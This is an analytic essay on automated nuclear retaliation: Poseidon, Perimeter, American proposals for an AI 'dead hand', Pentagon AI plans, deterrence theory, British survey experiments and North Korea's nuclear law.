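At 110 km/h, Poseidon would take 91 hours, or almost four days, to travel 10,000 km. It might have to go more slowly, because higher speeds make more noise. The table includes 46 km/h, roughly the speed Lemmer gives for an American attack submarine.

| Distance | At 46 km/h | At 110 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 9 days | 91 hours | 77 hours |
| 5,000 km | 4.5 days | 45 hours | 38 hours |
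| 500 km | 11 hours | 4.5 hours | 4 hours |

If an automatic trigger saved ten minutes of deliberation, that would be less than 0.2 per cent of the 91-hour journey. Even a Poseidon already waiting 500 km off the American coast would arrive hours after the missiles.

Lowther and McGiffin nevertheless listed Poseidon in 2019 among the hard-to-detect Russian weapons they cited to argue that American leaders are running out of time. They have a point, since an undetected torpedo gives no warning, however long it has been travelling. Lemmer cites an American naval officer, Joshua Portzer, who argued that Russia could use Poseidon in a surprise attack on a naval base such as Norfolk or San Diego. But an automatic trigger cannot react to a weapon that its sensors have missed. Poseidon also could not reach inland missile silos, and submarines on patrol would survive the loss of a port.

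Russia's stated reason for Poseidon is American missile defence. When Putin presented the weapon in 2018, he warned that these defences could eventually make Russia's missiles worthless, and Poseidon avoids them by travelling under water. Sutton's *Killing KANYON* (2018) also describes a hedge against better missile defences as the most straightforward explanation. Poseidon is harder to justify as a military investment. Russia can already hit American cities with missiles, and an underwater explosion would probably do less damage than one in the air. Lemmer quotes the analyst Michael Kofman's view that improving existing weapons would have been "infinitely cheaper".

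Poseidon's slowness gives it an unusual use against decapitation. Russian leaders could release it before they died, and it would keep going after the command system had collapsed. That would ensure some retaliation without leaving the decision to a computer. But the leaders would have to commit early, perhaps on uncertain warning, and might be unable to change their minds. Perimeter, at least in Podvig's account, lets them prepare to retaliate in a crisis without yet launching a weapon.

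### Nuclear warheads without a crew

The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he had proposed a similar weapon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo, in the 1960s and that Soviet naval leaders rejected it. Russia's present government has spent more than a decade developing Poseidon. American intelligence had counted at least 11 trials by 2019, according to Lemmer, and Russia has since built a submarine to carry it. Russia is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could stay in the air far longer than an ordinary one.

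Russia is evidently willing to put a nuclear warhead on an uncrewed vehicle that travels for days and may be impossible to recall. That does not mean it would let a machine decide to use a nuclear weapon. Each Poseidon now planned for service would be launched from a crewed submarine, and official statements do not suggest that the weapon chooses when to attack.

A version launched from the seabed would be more worrying, because no crew would be beside it to check a launch order and an automatic signal from shore could launch it directly. Lemmer reports rumours of such a weapon, sometimes called Skif, which a surface ship would lower to the bottom to wait for an order. Since the weapon would stay in one place, a cable could keep it in contact with shore. The public evidence for Skif is mainly a special-purpose ship, the Akademik Aleksandrov, with modifications that might allow it to handle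 the weapon.

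## American proposals for an AI dead hand, and what the government is building

The best-known American proposal for automatic retaliation is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a 2019 article by two teachers of nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. Lowther was then director of research and education at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute and taught courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force. McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel who had spent 17 years in nuclear work, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The article appeared on the website War on the Rocks, and Air University, the Air Force's centre for military education, also carries it. According to a closing note, the views are theirs alone and not those of the Defense Department.

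### The 2019 article

Lowther and McGiffin start with the shrinking time a president has to respond to an attack. They acknowledge that this time has been shrinking since missiles replaced the bombers of the 1950s, but argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles may soon make it too short for any response.

The article uses its most striking number, six minutes, in two different ways. It first quotes Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who gave six minutes as a possible flight time for a hypersonic cruise missile. Later it gives six minutes as the most time a president may have to decide. This treats the flight time of one short-range weapon as the president's general time limit, although an attack from Russian territory would still leave around 20 minutes.

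Before turning to AI, Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies and find fault with each.

- **A stronger second strike.** The United States would absorb an attack and then respond. They would put land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of replacing them in the same silos, which would overturn a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. The country would also have to accept many deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders.
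- **Pre-emption.** Better intelligence would reveal that an enemy was preparing to attack, and the president would strike first. They call this contrary to American values but possibly better than the destruction of the country.
- **Equal danger.** The United States would station missiles near its adversaries' borders and coasts, so that they had as little warning as Washington and would want to negotiate. They think this is essentially how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came about. If one power, such as China, refused to negotiate, the result would be an arms race.

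They describe a second-strike force as something the country would have to build, and hardly mention that American missile submarines already provide one.

Their fourth remedy is an AI-based command system. The president would approve responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the forces. They regard Perimeter as a simpler dead man's switch, because their system would assess the incoming attack itself. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) points out that such a system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before launching. It would therefore lack Perimeter's main safeguard against a false warning.

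The article's argument is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States "may need" an automated system, that AI might ease the time problem "to a small degree", and that AI's failures are numerous. They add that their main concern is not which remedy the government chooses. A few weeks later, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) explained that they had picked a provocative title to attract readers and had not expected so much interest, most of it critical.

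### The 2024 design

Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject in 2024, when both were vice presidents of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies. They put more weight than before on the growth of the Chinese, Russian and North Korean arsenals, and they described the system in more detail. They modeled it on a Naval Postgraduate School scheme for controlling uncrewed vessels, in which people work out the important decisions beforehand.

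A new president would choose a list of responses after the election, and both modes of the system would draw on it. Manual mode would recommend the closest match, and automatic mode would authorise it. Lowther and McGiffin imagine the president switching to automatic mode during a crisis and telling the adversary, in the hope that this would restrain both sides.

Lowther and McGiffin's best argument is that presidents need practice. Officials regularly rehearse a nuclear attack, but they say the president does not take part, and so would have to learn the job during the half hour of a real one. Working through the choices in peacetime would help, but it would help just as much if the system had no automatic mode, or if the president joined the exercises, which Lowther and McGiffin also suggest.

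They say the design avoids giving decision-making authority to AI, which is accurate only for manual mode. In automatic mode, the president decides in advance how to respond to a certain kind of attack, but the software decides whether that attack has occurred, and the missiles launch if it finds that it has.

### One attack in both modes

Suppose Russia fires 200 intercontinental missiles at the American silos. The president's list includes this case, with a stored order to fire silo and submarine missiles at Russian military bases. The system would wait for radar to confirm the satellite warning, since Lowther and McGiffin want to keep that kind of redundancy. The comparison of the two modes below uses the launch times given earlier and assumes that the president uses the available time in manual mode.

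| Minutes after the Russian launch | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the attack | 1 | 1 |
| Radars confirm it | 10 | 10 |
| Launch order goes out | 20 | 10 |
| Last silo missile leaves | 25 to 29 | 15 to 19 |
| Russian warheads land | 30 | 30 |
| Submarine missiles are ready | 35 | 25 |

In both modes the silo missiles launch in time. Automatic mode launches them ten minutes earlier, which helps only if the president would have failed to decide by minute 20, and it leaves ten fewer minutes for someone to discover a mistake. It also has the submarine missiles ready before the Russian warheads land instead of after, but the submarines were not at risk from those warheads.

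Automatic mode matters more if a missile fired from close to the coast could kill the president within six minutes. The system would then have to act on satellite data alone or on a very brief radar track. Automatic mode would ensure that an order went out, although a surviving successor could still order the submarines to fire later.

### When nothing on the list fits

A real attack might not match any of the stored cases. Suppose a submarine in the Atlantic launches twelve missiles. Some are heading for air bases, and others could reach either a base or Washington. The stored cases include a limited strike on bases, which the president would answer with a similar strike, and an attack on the leadership, which the president would answer with most of the arsenal. The software has to work out which case is closer to the real attack.

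One simple method would score every attack from 0 to 1 on its size and on the danger to the country's leaders, then add up the differences.

| | Size | Danger to leaders | Difference from the real attack | Difference if danger counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 0.1 | 0.6 | | |
| Stored case: limited strike on bases | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Stored case: attack on the leadership | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

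With equal weights, the incoming attack more closely matches the limited strike, and the system fires at a few Russian bases. If the programmers give danger to leaders double weight, the closer match is the attack on the leadership, and the system fires most of the arsenal. The president chose both responses but may never have seen the weights that determine which one is used.

Lowther and McGiffin would call in a human when the system's algorithms disagree about the data. In this example, the algorithms could all agree about the twelve missiles and still find no stored case that matches them well. The 2024 article refers only to the "closest" stored option and gives no rule for an attack that is unlike any of them. Designers could limit how poor a match the system may accept and refer anything beyond that limit to the president. That would be much safer, but an enemy could then try to avoid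 automatic retaliation by planning an unusual attack. An enemy who knew the stored options could also shape an attack to draw a mild response.

A longer list would reduce the problem but not remove it. If five features describe an attack and each can take four values, there are 1,024 combinations, and a president who spent one minute on each would need about 17 hours. The right response might also depend on things the sensors do not measure, such as whether a war was already under way or whether the enemy's government had just lost control of a submarine. The list could also be years old. Lowther and McGiffin do not say whether it would lapse if the president died and the vice president took over.

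### O'Brien's reply

O'Brien answered the 2019 article within weeks. Besides disputing the missiles' speed, he argued that an AI dead hand is unnecessary because Russia's new weapons are mainly meant to get past American missile defences and do not affect the submarines at sea. Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly told Field that a country that can always retaliate can tolerate some variation in the speed of an attack. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first. This is true, but launching sooner would not stop the missiles already in flight. It could save American lives only by deterring the attack beforehand or by destroying enemy weapons still on the ground.

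O'Brien's second objection is that an enemy would feed the system false information by flooding American sensors with misleading data before a conflict, if only to hide its movements. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the computer program that beat every human at the board game Go, while conceding that a nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. O'Brien replied that Go players can see where every stone is, whereas in a nuclear crisis even the location of forces is uncertain.

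The data would also get worse as the crisis went on. Satellites, communication networks and analysis centres that serve both nuclear and conventional forces could be among the early targets of a conventional war. If an automatic system treats lost data as a sign of nuclear attack, ordinary battle damage could set it off. O'Brien asks how a system that ignores the loss would solve the problem any better than the people it replaces. This objection is strong because the system is supposed to be most useful when the command network is failing.

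O'Brien quotes a rule from a 1970s IBM training document that a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be held accountable. In his view, a person must make any decision about millions of deaths.

The 2024 design partly addresses this. The president would have chosen each response and switched on automatic mode, so someone could be blamed. But if the system mistook a false alarm for a stored case, the president would have approved the response but not its use in a false alarm. To guard against deception, Lowther and McGiffin rely on agreement among several algorithms, which may all depend on the same bad data. They call for redundancy against single points of failure but do not explain how the automatic mode should behave when it loses several data feeds at once.

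O'Brien also lists cheaper ways to keep leaders in command: mobile command posts, duplicate communications, letters of last resort on submarines, and a new Air Force One that can refuel in flight. Refuelling would let a president already in the air stay there many hours longer, but it would not help one who was in the White House when a missile with a six-minute flight was launched. Letters of last resort would work only if the navy also put the unlocking codes on board. More command posts and transmitters are the most convincing proposals, since they would help whether an attack killed leaders or damaged communications.

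O'Brien did not object to AI in intelligence work. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the two until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis was over. With software that made such connections quickly, they could have told President Kennedy, while his commanders were planning an invasion, that nuclear warheads had probably arrived in Cuba. O'Brien wanted AI only to help people decide. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, also called for a more informed debate than "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets".

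### Did officials want an automatic trigger?

Some weeks before Lowther and McGiffin published their first article, The Spectator Australia's *Will Trump enter the hypersonic nuclear arms race?* (2019) reported that the Pentagon was urgently reviewing how the president might launch nuclear missiles, and that "some officials" argued AI should manage the response and have the power to launch without human intervention.

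The report names no official or office, and the only document it quotes is a military doctrine on nuclear operations that the Pentagon had put online by mistake. The doctrine concerns the use of nuclear weapons in a wider war, and the quoted passage does not mention AI. The report also wrongly describes the president entering launch codes into the "football" briefcase, and it predicted that hypersonic missiles would make mutual deterrence obsolete within five years. It offers too little evidence to show that the government was considering an automatic trigger in 2019, though somebody in the Pentagon may well have favoured one.

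The clearest official response came that September from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He told a conference at Georgetown University that nobody supported AI in the Defense Department more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reported that nuclear command and control was the last thing he would combine with AI. Asked about the claim that America needed a dead hand, he said he had read the article and his immediate answer was "No. We do not."

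Shanahan did not run the nuclear forces. One of his reasons was that the technology was immature, and that reason could weaken as AI improves. His other reason, that the use of nuclear weapons is "the ultimate human decision", does not depend on technology. In 2025, after he had retired and AI had advanced a great deal, he still held that only people should authorise a launch.

### What the government is building

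The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command system for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review found that the last comprehensive update was almost three decades old and that cyberattacks and weapons in space were a growing threat. *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020) reports that the Trump administration asked for $7 billion for this work in fiscal year 2021, about a quarter of its request for nuclear modernisation. The Congressional Budget Office expected the work to cost $77 billion over ten years. Neither the policy review nor the budget documents made more automation a specific goal, partly because many of the old components were already automated.

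Officials have since become more open about using AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that the updated systems would include AI and machine learning, as Breaking Defense (2024) reported. In his written statement to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays quotes, he promised that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Strategic Command has also invited companies and universities to join an "innovation alliance" on nuclear command technology, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*.

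One planned use is interpreting sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce the number of false tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of past launches, or detect a faulty sensor. In November 2026, Agahi described the early-warning system as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the information and assessing the threat.

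In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the system should merge radar, satellite images, video and secret intelligence reports, and display the results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Each alert would include a confidence score.

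AI could also speed up planning. Cotton said in November 2024 that when a president asks for military options, he would like to provide them in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He joked that Strategic Command had no WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*, and would never have one. He wanted help with intelligence and with tracking the condition of his forces.

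The proposal most relevant to submarines is to use AI to route orders from the president to the forces. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, told a conference in March 2025 that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for such an order. He argued that no operator could tell which of a hundred possible routes an enemy had compromised. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), which reported the event, also quotes a Space Force colonel on using AI to predict equipment failures.

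Routing software would address the weakest link in the chain that carries orders to a submarine, while leaving the launch decision with the president. But because submarine crews do not acknowledge orders, the software could not detect whether a message had arrived. The military now sends orders over several routes at once, and picking a single best route would also make the system more fragile. The software would therefore be better used to add routes than to choose between them.

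The Pentagon's AI effort does not seem to centre on nuclear command. According to an interview that War on the Rocks published after the 2026 campaign against Iran, the effort is mainly directed at planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, with some AI used in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Hays's independent review of January 2026 found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points. He attributes this partly to prudence and partly to an inability to settle the question.

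### Do the pieces add up to a machine that decides?

Michael Klare, who writes on defence for the Arms Control Association, warned in 2020 that the danger lay in gradual automation. He accepted that no Pentagon plan resembled the rogue computers in films and that humans might keep the final authority to launch, but he said the plans involved "essential building blocks" of a highly automated system. Machines in that system would do most of the work of judging an enemy's intentions and narrowing down the possible responses, leaving the president with the final decision but fewer and fewer choices.

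Six years later, the evidence supports part of this.

| Task | Software | Status by late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting missiles | Filters false tracks | In development in 2024, added to older automation | Operators judge whether the threat is real |
| Combining data | Produces alerts with confidence scores | Pentagon seeking suppliers | Depends on the setting that commanders choose |
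| Preparing options | Helps planners work faster | In development, according to Strategic Command | Staff present the options and the president chooses |
| Sending the order | Picks communication routes | Proposed by a senior officer | The president gives the order |
| Authorising a launch | Matches an attack to a stored response | Private proposal that officials reject | Nothing once automatic mode is on |

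The data-combining project fits Klare's prediction most closely. The Defense Innovation Unit wants alerts that can support workflows in which an analyst must give approval ("in the loop"), workflows in which a human watches and can step in ("on the loop"), and fully automated workflows. It also wants direct links between machines to drive automated command and control. But Peck describes the project as a tool for missile defence, where operators have seconds to decide which missiles to shoot at and a mistake could waste a scarce interceptor. Nothing he reports connects it to launching nuclear weapons, although a fast, high-confidence alert could easily influence the people who advise the president.

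Klare expected the connection to come through a Pentagon programme now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which links sensors and weapons across the services. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said in 2020 that this network and nuclear command were "intertwined", but added that some nuclear elements would have to stay separate. In 2026 Hays still described the programme as focused on conventional operations and noted that the Air Force's contribution had not formally become part of nuclear operations. The merger Klare foresaw may be happening in secret, but no public document confirms it.

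More software does not always reduce people's role. If software removes a false track in the first minute, the president does not have to decide under pressure how to respond. Hays suggests that clearer warning data could leave time for a longer conference with more advisers. Faster planning could give a president more choices, or it could lead everyone to expect an answer sooner. The result depends on whether commanders use the saved minutes for discussion or plan to launch earlier.

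Klare's warning is strongest on the preparation of options. A president with a few minutes will probably choose from the list on the screen, so whoever or whatever makes the list has a large part in the decision. Human staff and written war plans already shape that list. Software would make it harder to question if nobody in the room could explain why an option had been left out. In his statement to the Senate, Cotton promised a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as carrying it out, which would cover preparing the options if Strategic Command applies it strictly. Neuman described the human's job more narrowly, as making sure the data being transmitted is right.

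A system that detects attacks, recommends responses and routes orders would already do most of what Lowther and McGiffin want from manual mode. Letting it launch weapons automatically would be a different kind of step, but would mainly require someone to connect its recommendations to the launch codes. Policy, rather than technology, has been the main barrier since the 1980s. Better software might weaken that barrier by making an automatic trigger seem trustworthy.

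The tools under development may do more to encourage a first strike than to create a dead hand. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the neglected risk is "left of launch", a military term for stopping missiles before they leave the ground by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing. AI that predicts a launch and finds the launchers would make such attacks more tempting. They resemble the pre-emption that Lowther and McGiffin described in 2019 and called un-American, and a president could order one even with every human safeguard in place. Shanahan's 2025 warning, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, also applies to these tools: when AI merges scattered data into one clear picture, it "may create false confidence" in what leaders are seeing.

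## Why a government might want automatic retaliation, and why most leaders would refuse it

A government with submarines hidden at sea can retaliate after an attack, but an enemy may doubt that it would. Suppose an attack destroys most of a country's silo missiles but spares its cities. The president could order the submarines to fire at the enemy's cities, knowing that the enemy would then destroy the president's own. Retaliating would save nobody and could kill millions more people, so an attacker might gamble that the president would hold back. Automatic retaliation would make that gamble much riskier. This argument does not depend on warning time, and it applies equally to submarine and silo missiles.

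### Giving up the choice

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that people can strengthen their position in a conflict by giving up some of their own options. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees it happen and still has time to turn, and the two will crash if both throw out their wheels.

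An automatic trigger has to meet the same conditions. A secret trigger deters nobody, which is the central joke of the film *Dr. Strangelove* and was a real weakness of Perimeter as a threat. The trigger must also be hard to switch off, because otherwise an enemy who expects the leader to back down at the last minute has no more reason to fear the trigger than to fear the leader. But the off switch is also a main protection against a false alarm, so making the trigger harder to switch off makes it less safe. Lowther and McGiffin do not resolve this problem, since a president who can turn on their automatic mode in a crisis can presumably turn it off again.

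Schelling also described a weaker kind of commitment, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never deliberately start a suicidal war can still take steps that make one more likely, such as putting forces on high alert. The enemy may then back down for fear that events will get out of control. An unreliable automatic trigger would work the same way, because its faults would make war more likely.

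How firmly a government needs to commit to retaliation depends on what it wants to prevent. Let *G* be an attacker's gain if the victim does not retaliate, *L* the attacker's loss if the victim does, and *q* the chance of retaliation. An attack is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*) × *G* is greater than *q* × *L*, so *q* has to be below *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If the loss would be 100 times the gain, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack. A machine that raised the chance from 90 to 100 per cent would not change such an attacker's decision. For a country with submarines at sea, automation therefore adds little to the threat of retaliation for a nuclear attack.

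### Protecting a conquest

Committing to a threat in advance matters more when others would otherwise doubt it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a government could seize territory and then use an automated nuclear threat to stop others from taking it back. Joshua Schwartz studies emerging technology at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz is the political scientist and former Pentagon official who testified on China's undersea programme.

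Perimeter and the American proposals are meant to answer a nuclear attack on the homeland. A conqueror would be threatening to use nuclear weapons first, over land it could survive without, against an alliance that could retaliate. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied past nuclear threats and found little evidence that they achieve anything beyond self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the loss of territory, but India fought back and the attempt failed.

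In theory, a machine could make such a threat believable because it would carry the threat out even when doing so was irrational. But the machine would need a far more sensitive trigger than Perimeter, which responds only after nuclear explosions. To protect a conquest, it would have to react to conventional missiles or aircraft, which are common near any war zone and easy to misread.

### The British experiments

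Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British citizens and members of parliament, and published the full results in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). All three experiments use a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

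In one version, people keep control of the weapons. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will launch them automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they confirm that the system is on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

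| | First public study | Second public study | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and sample | September 2023, 800 people | February 2024, about 1,060 people | October 2024, 117 members |
| Threats each person saw | One, assigned at random | One, assigned at random | Both, in random order |
| Estimated chance that Russia would fire | 12.3 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | About 39 per cent for both |
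| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower if automated | No significant difference | Nine points lower if automated |
| Expected risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | No significant difference |

According to the August article, the public's belief increased by over 13 points. This figure probably comes from the second study, since the article mentions more than 1,000 citizens. It is the rise in the average estimate of the danger, not the percentage of people who changed their minds.

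In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human-controlled one. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to make people see Russia as more threatening and want more military spending, but it did neither.

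According to the commitment argument, people should find the automated threat more believable and therefore be more willing to back down. Only the first study found both effects. It also had the starkest wording, in which a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the second study, the public still found the automated threat more believable but was not significantly more willing to back down.

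The members of parliament showed the opposite pattern. They were more willing to back down, although they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when facing an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The members may also have thought it easier to justify retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented danger. Both explanations are plausible, but they differ from the commitment argument, in which the target backs down because it is more certain that the threat will be carried out.

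### From a survey to a crisis

No government has openly made an automated nuclear threat, so there are no historical cases to compare. An experiment can isolate the effect of automation by changing only whether a person or a machine controls the weapons. It cannot reproduce days of fear and argument, or pressure from allies. A prime minister would also have secret intelligence and military advice that most members of parliament would not.

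The parliamentary sample is small, so a nine-point difference among 117 people is a net shift of only ten or eleven members. Each member also saw both threats, which may have drawn attention to the difference the researchers were studying. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found experiments of this type still give valid results.

The public's answers matter because leaders pay attention to them. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a country without nuclear weapons, and made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible to them. A machine that frightened voters might therefore influence their government even if its leaders were not convinced.

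Even if the results carried over fully to a real crisis, Russia's leaders would do better to announce the machine and leave it off than to turn it on. Suppose the nine-point shift made NATO nine percentage points more likely to stay out, and that Russia's leaders considered a nuclear war 1,000 times as bad as the conquest was good. Turning on the machine would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of nuclear war by less than about one in 11,000. A machine that fired at the first sign of NATO aircraft would raise it by far more, since over 40 per cent of the public in the first study still wanted to send aircraft.

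### Bluffing about a machine

Other governments have reason to doubt any claim to have automated a launch, because a bluff could bring the same benefit at less risk. They would also find it nearly impossible to check such a claim. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state would not share its source code, for fear that an enemy would find a weakness. Even if inspectors saw the code, they could not be sure that the same program would be running the next day. A successful test would prove that the machine could launch a missile, but not that anyone had switched it on.

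Schwartz and Horowitz think some claims would still be believable. A leader who makes one in public risks embarrassment if it turns out to be false, and spies may find evidence either way. A government that is losing a war, or an autocrat known to distrust the army, might also seem desperate enough to automate retaliation. They add that a reasonable chance that the machine is on may be enough to make the other side consider backing down.

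The experiments did not test this last point, because the scenario made clear that the machine was on. If the effect shrinks in proportion to belief, a government that saw a one-in-four chance that the claim was true would raise its estimate of the danger by about three points instead of twelve. The bluff could also backfire if the other side believed it and tried to disable the machine with a cyberattack or a strike on its sensors.

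A quarrel in 2025 shows how vague such a threat can be. Donald Trump had shortened his deadline for Russia to agree to end the war in Ukraine, and was trading insults online with Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who was then deputy chairman of the country's Security Council. On 31 July Medvedev told Trump on Telegram to remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the legendary "dead hand" could be. The next day Trump announced on social media that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words.

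Medvedev did not claim that Russia had switched anything on, and he did not command its nuclear forces. Trump did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered, and nobody outside the two governments could check whether they had moved. If they were missile submarines, moving them would have changed little, because their missiles can reach Russia from much of the ocean. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said a few days later that American submarines were always on duty anyway and urged everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric. At least in public, Trump responded to Medvedev's hint of a dead hand with a nuclear signal of his own rather than backing down.

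### North Korea's rule

North Korea has made the most explicit public commitment to automatic retaliation. Under a law it passed in September 2022, if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, interprets this as a warning that killing its leader, Kim Jong Un, would not neutralise its weapons. South Korea and the United States had simulated such an attack in joint exercises.

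The condition is much broader than Perimeter's. The command system only has to be in danger, and the attack does not have to be nuclear, so a conventional missile aimed at Kim's bunker could be enough.

People would probably still order and carry out a strike launched "automatically". *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, concludes that Kim would probably prepare an order beforehand for commanders to carry out against targets already chosen. The law also sets up a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from the decision to its execution. No public evidence shows that North Korea has connected sensors to its missiles so that they can launch by themselves.

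In May 2026 several news outlets, including Fox News in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, reported that a revised constitution now required an automatic strike if Kim was killed. But the sentence Fox News quotes from the "updated provision" is almost identical to the one in the 2022 law. In the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), Article 89, the constitution's article on nuclear command, places the nuclear forces under Kim's command and allows him to delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. It does not mention an automatic strike.

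North Korea published the constitution in November, and the text confirmed earlier reports of Kim's expanded powers (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) lists wider authority over nuclear forces among the four main changes, but not an automatic strike. The automatic rule therefore comes from the 2022 law, while the new constitution adds a way for Kim to delegate the decision.

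Specialists disagree about how new this is. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. In its *Quick Take* (2026), 38 North says the article very likely only publicises existing plans, which it traces to the 2022 law. But 38 North's 2022 analysis found nothing in that law to suggest that Kim intended to pass launch authority to a successor.

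That earlier analysis also explains why a dictator might be tempted by an automatic system. If Kim names a successor, he creates a possible rival. If he gives his generals authority in advance, he has to trust men he replaces unusually often. And after his death, whoever was in charge might decide not to retaliate, hoping to survive. A machine would avoid these problems because it would have no ambitions and no wish to live.

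### Would leaders surrender the decision?

Peter Singer, an American defence analyst, thinks political leaders would not automate nuclear retaliation. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that they have too much confidence in their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed automation would face a public outcry, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, may order a nuclear launch.

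Singer adds that armed forces have little need for AI in this role. AI helps them in conventional war, where they must find and strike thousands of moving targets, but they choose most nuclear targets in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence about China's general priorities, although a government would be unlikely to advertise for an automatic trigger.

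Singer's argument is strongest for a leader who expects to be alive and able to decide. A dead hand is meant for when the leader is dead or unable to decide, and the alternative to a machine is someone else's judgement. A leader who wants to control everything might prefer a machine that follows his instructions to a general who may not. Singer also goes too far when he says that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, in agreeing in 2024 to keep the launch decision with humans, gave up something they would never have considered. Soviet officials did consider a fully automatic system, though the leadership rejected it, as Singer would have predicted.

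Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that Russia has more reason to automate than the United States. He says Russian leaders do not trust their people to use the weapons and have a less professional military, while an American president can be fairly confident that crews will obey. For Washington, keeping the human decision means only "a very stressful few minutes", so removing it would add a lot of risk for little benefit.

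Perimeter only partly fits this explanation. Its radio signal bypasses the silo crews, as one would expect from a government that doubted them, but Soviet leaders apparently still trusted the duty officers in the bunker. The leaders also had to worry that their orders would not reach even loyal crews.

### Fear of decapitation

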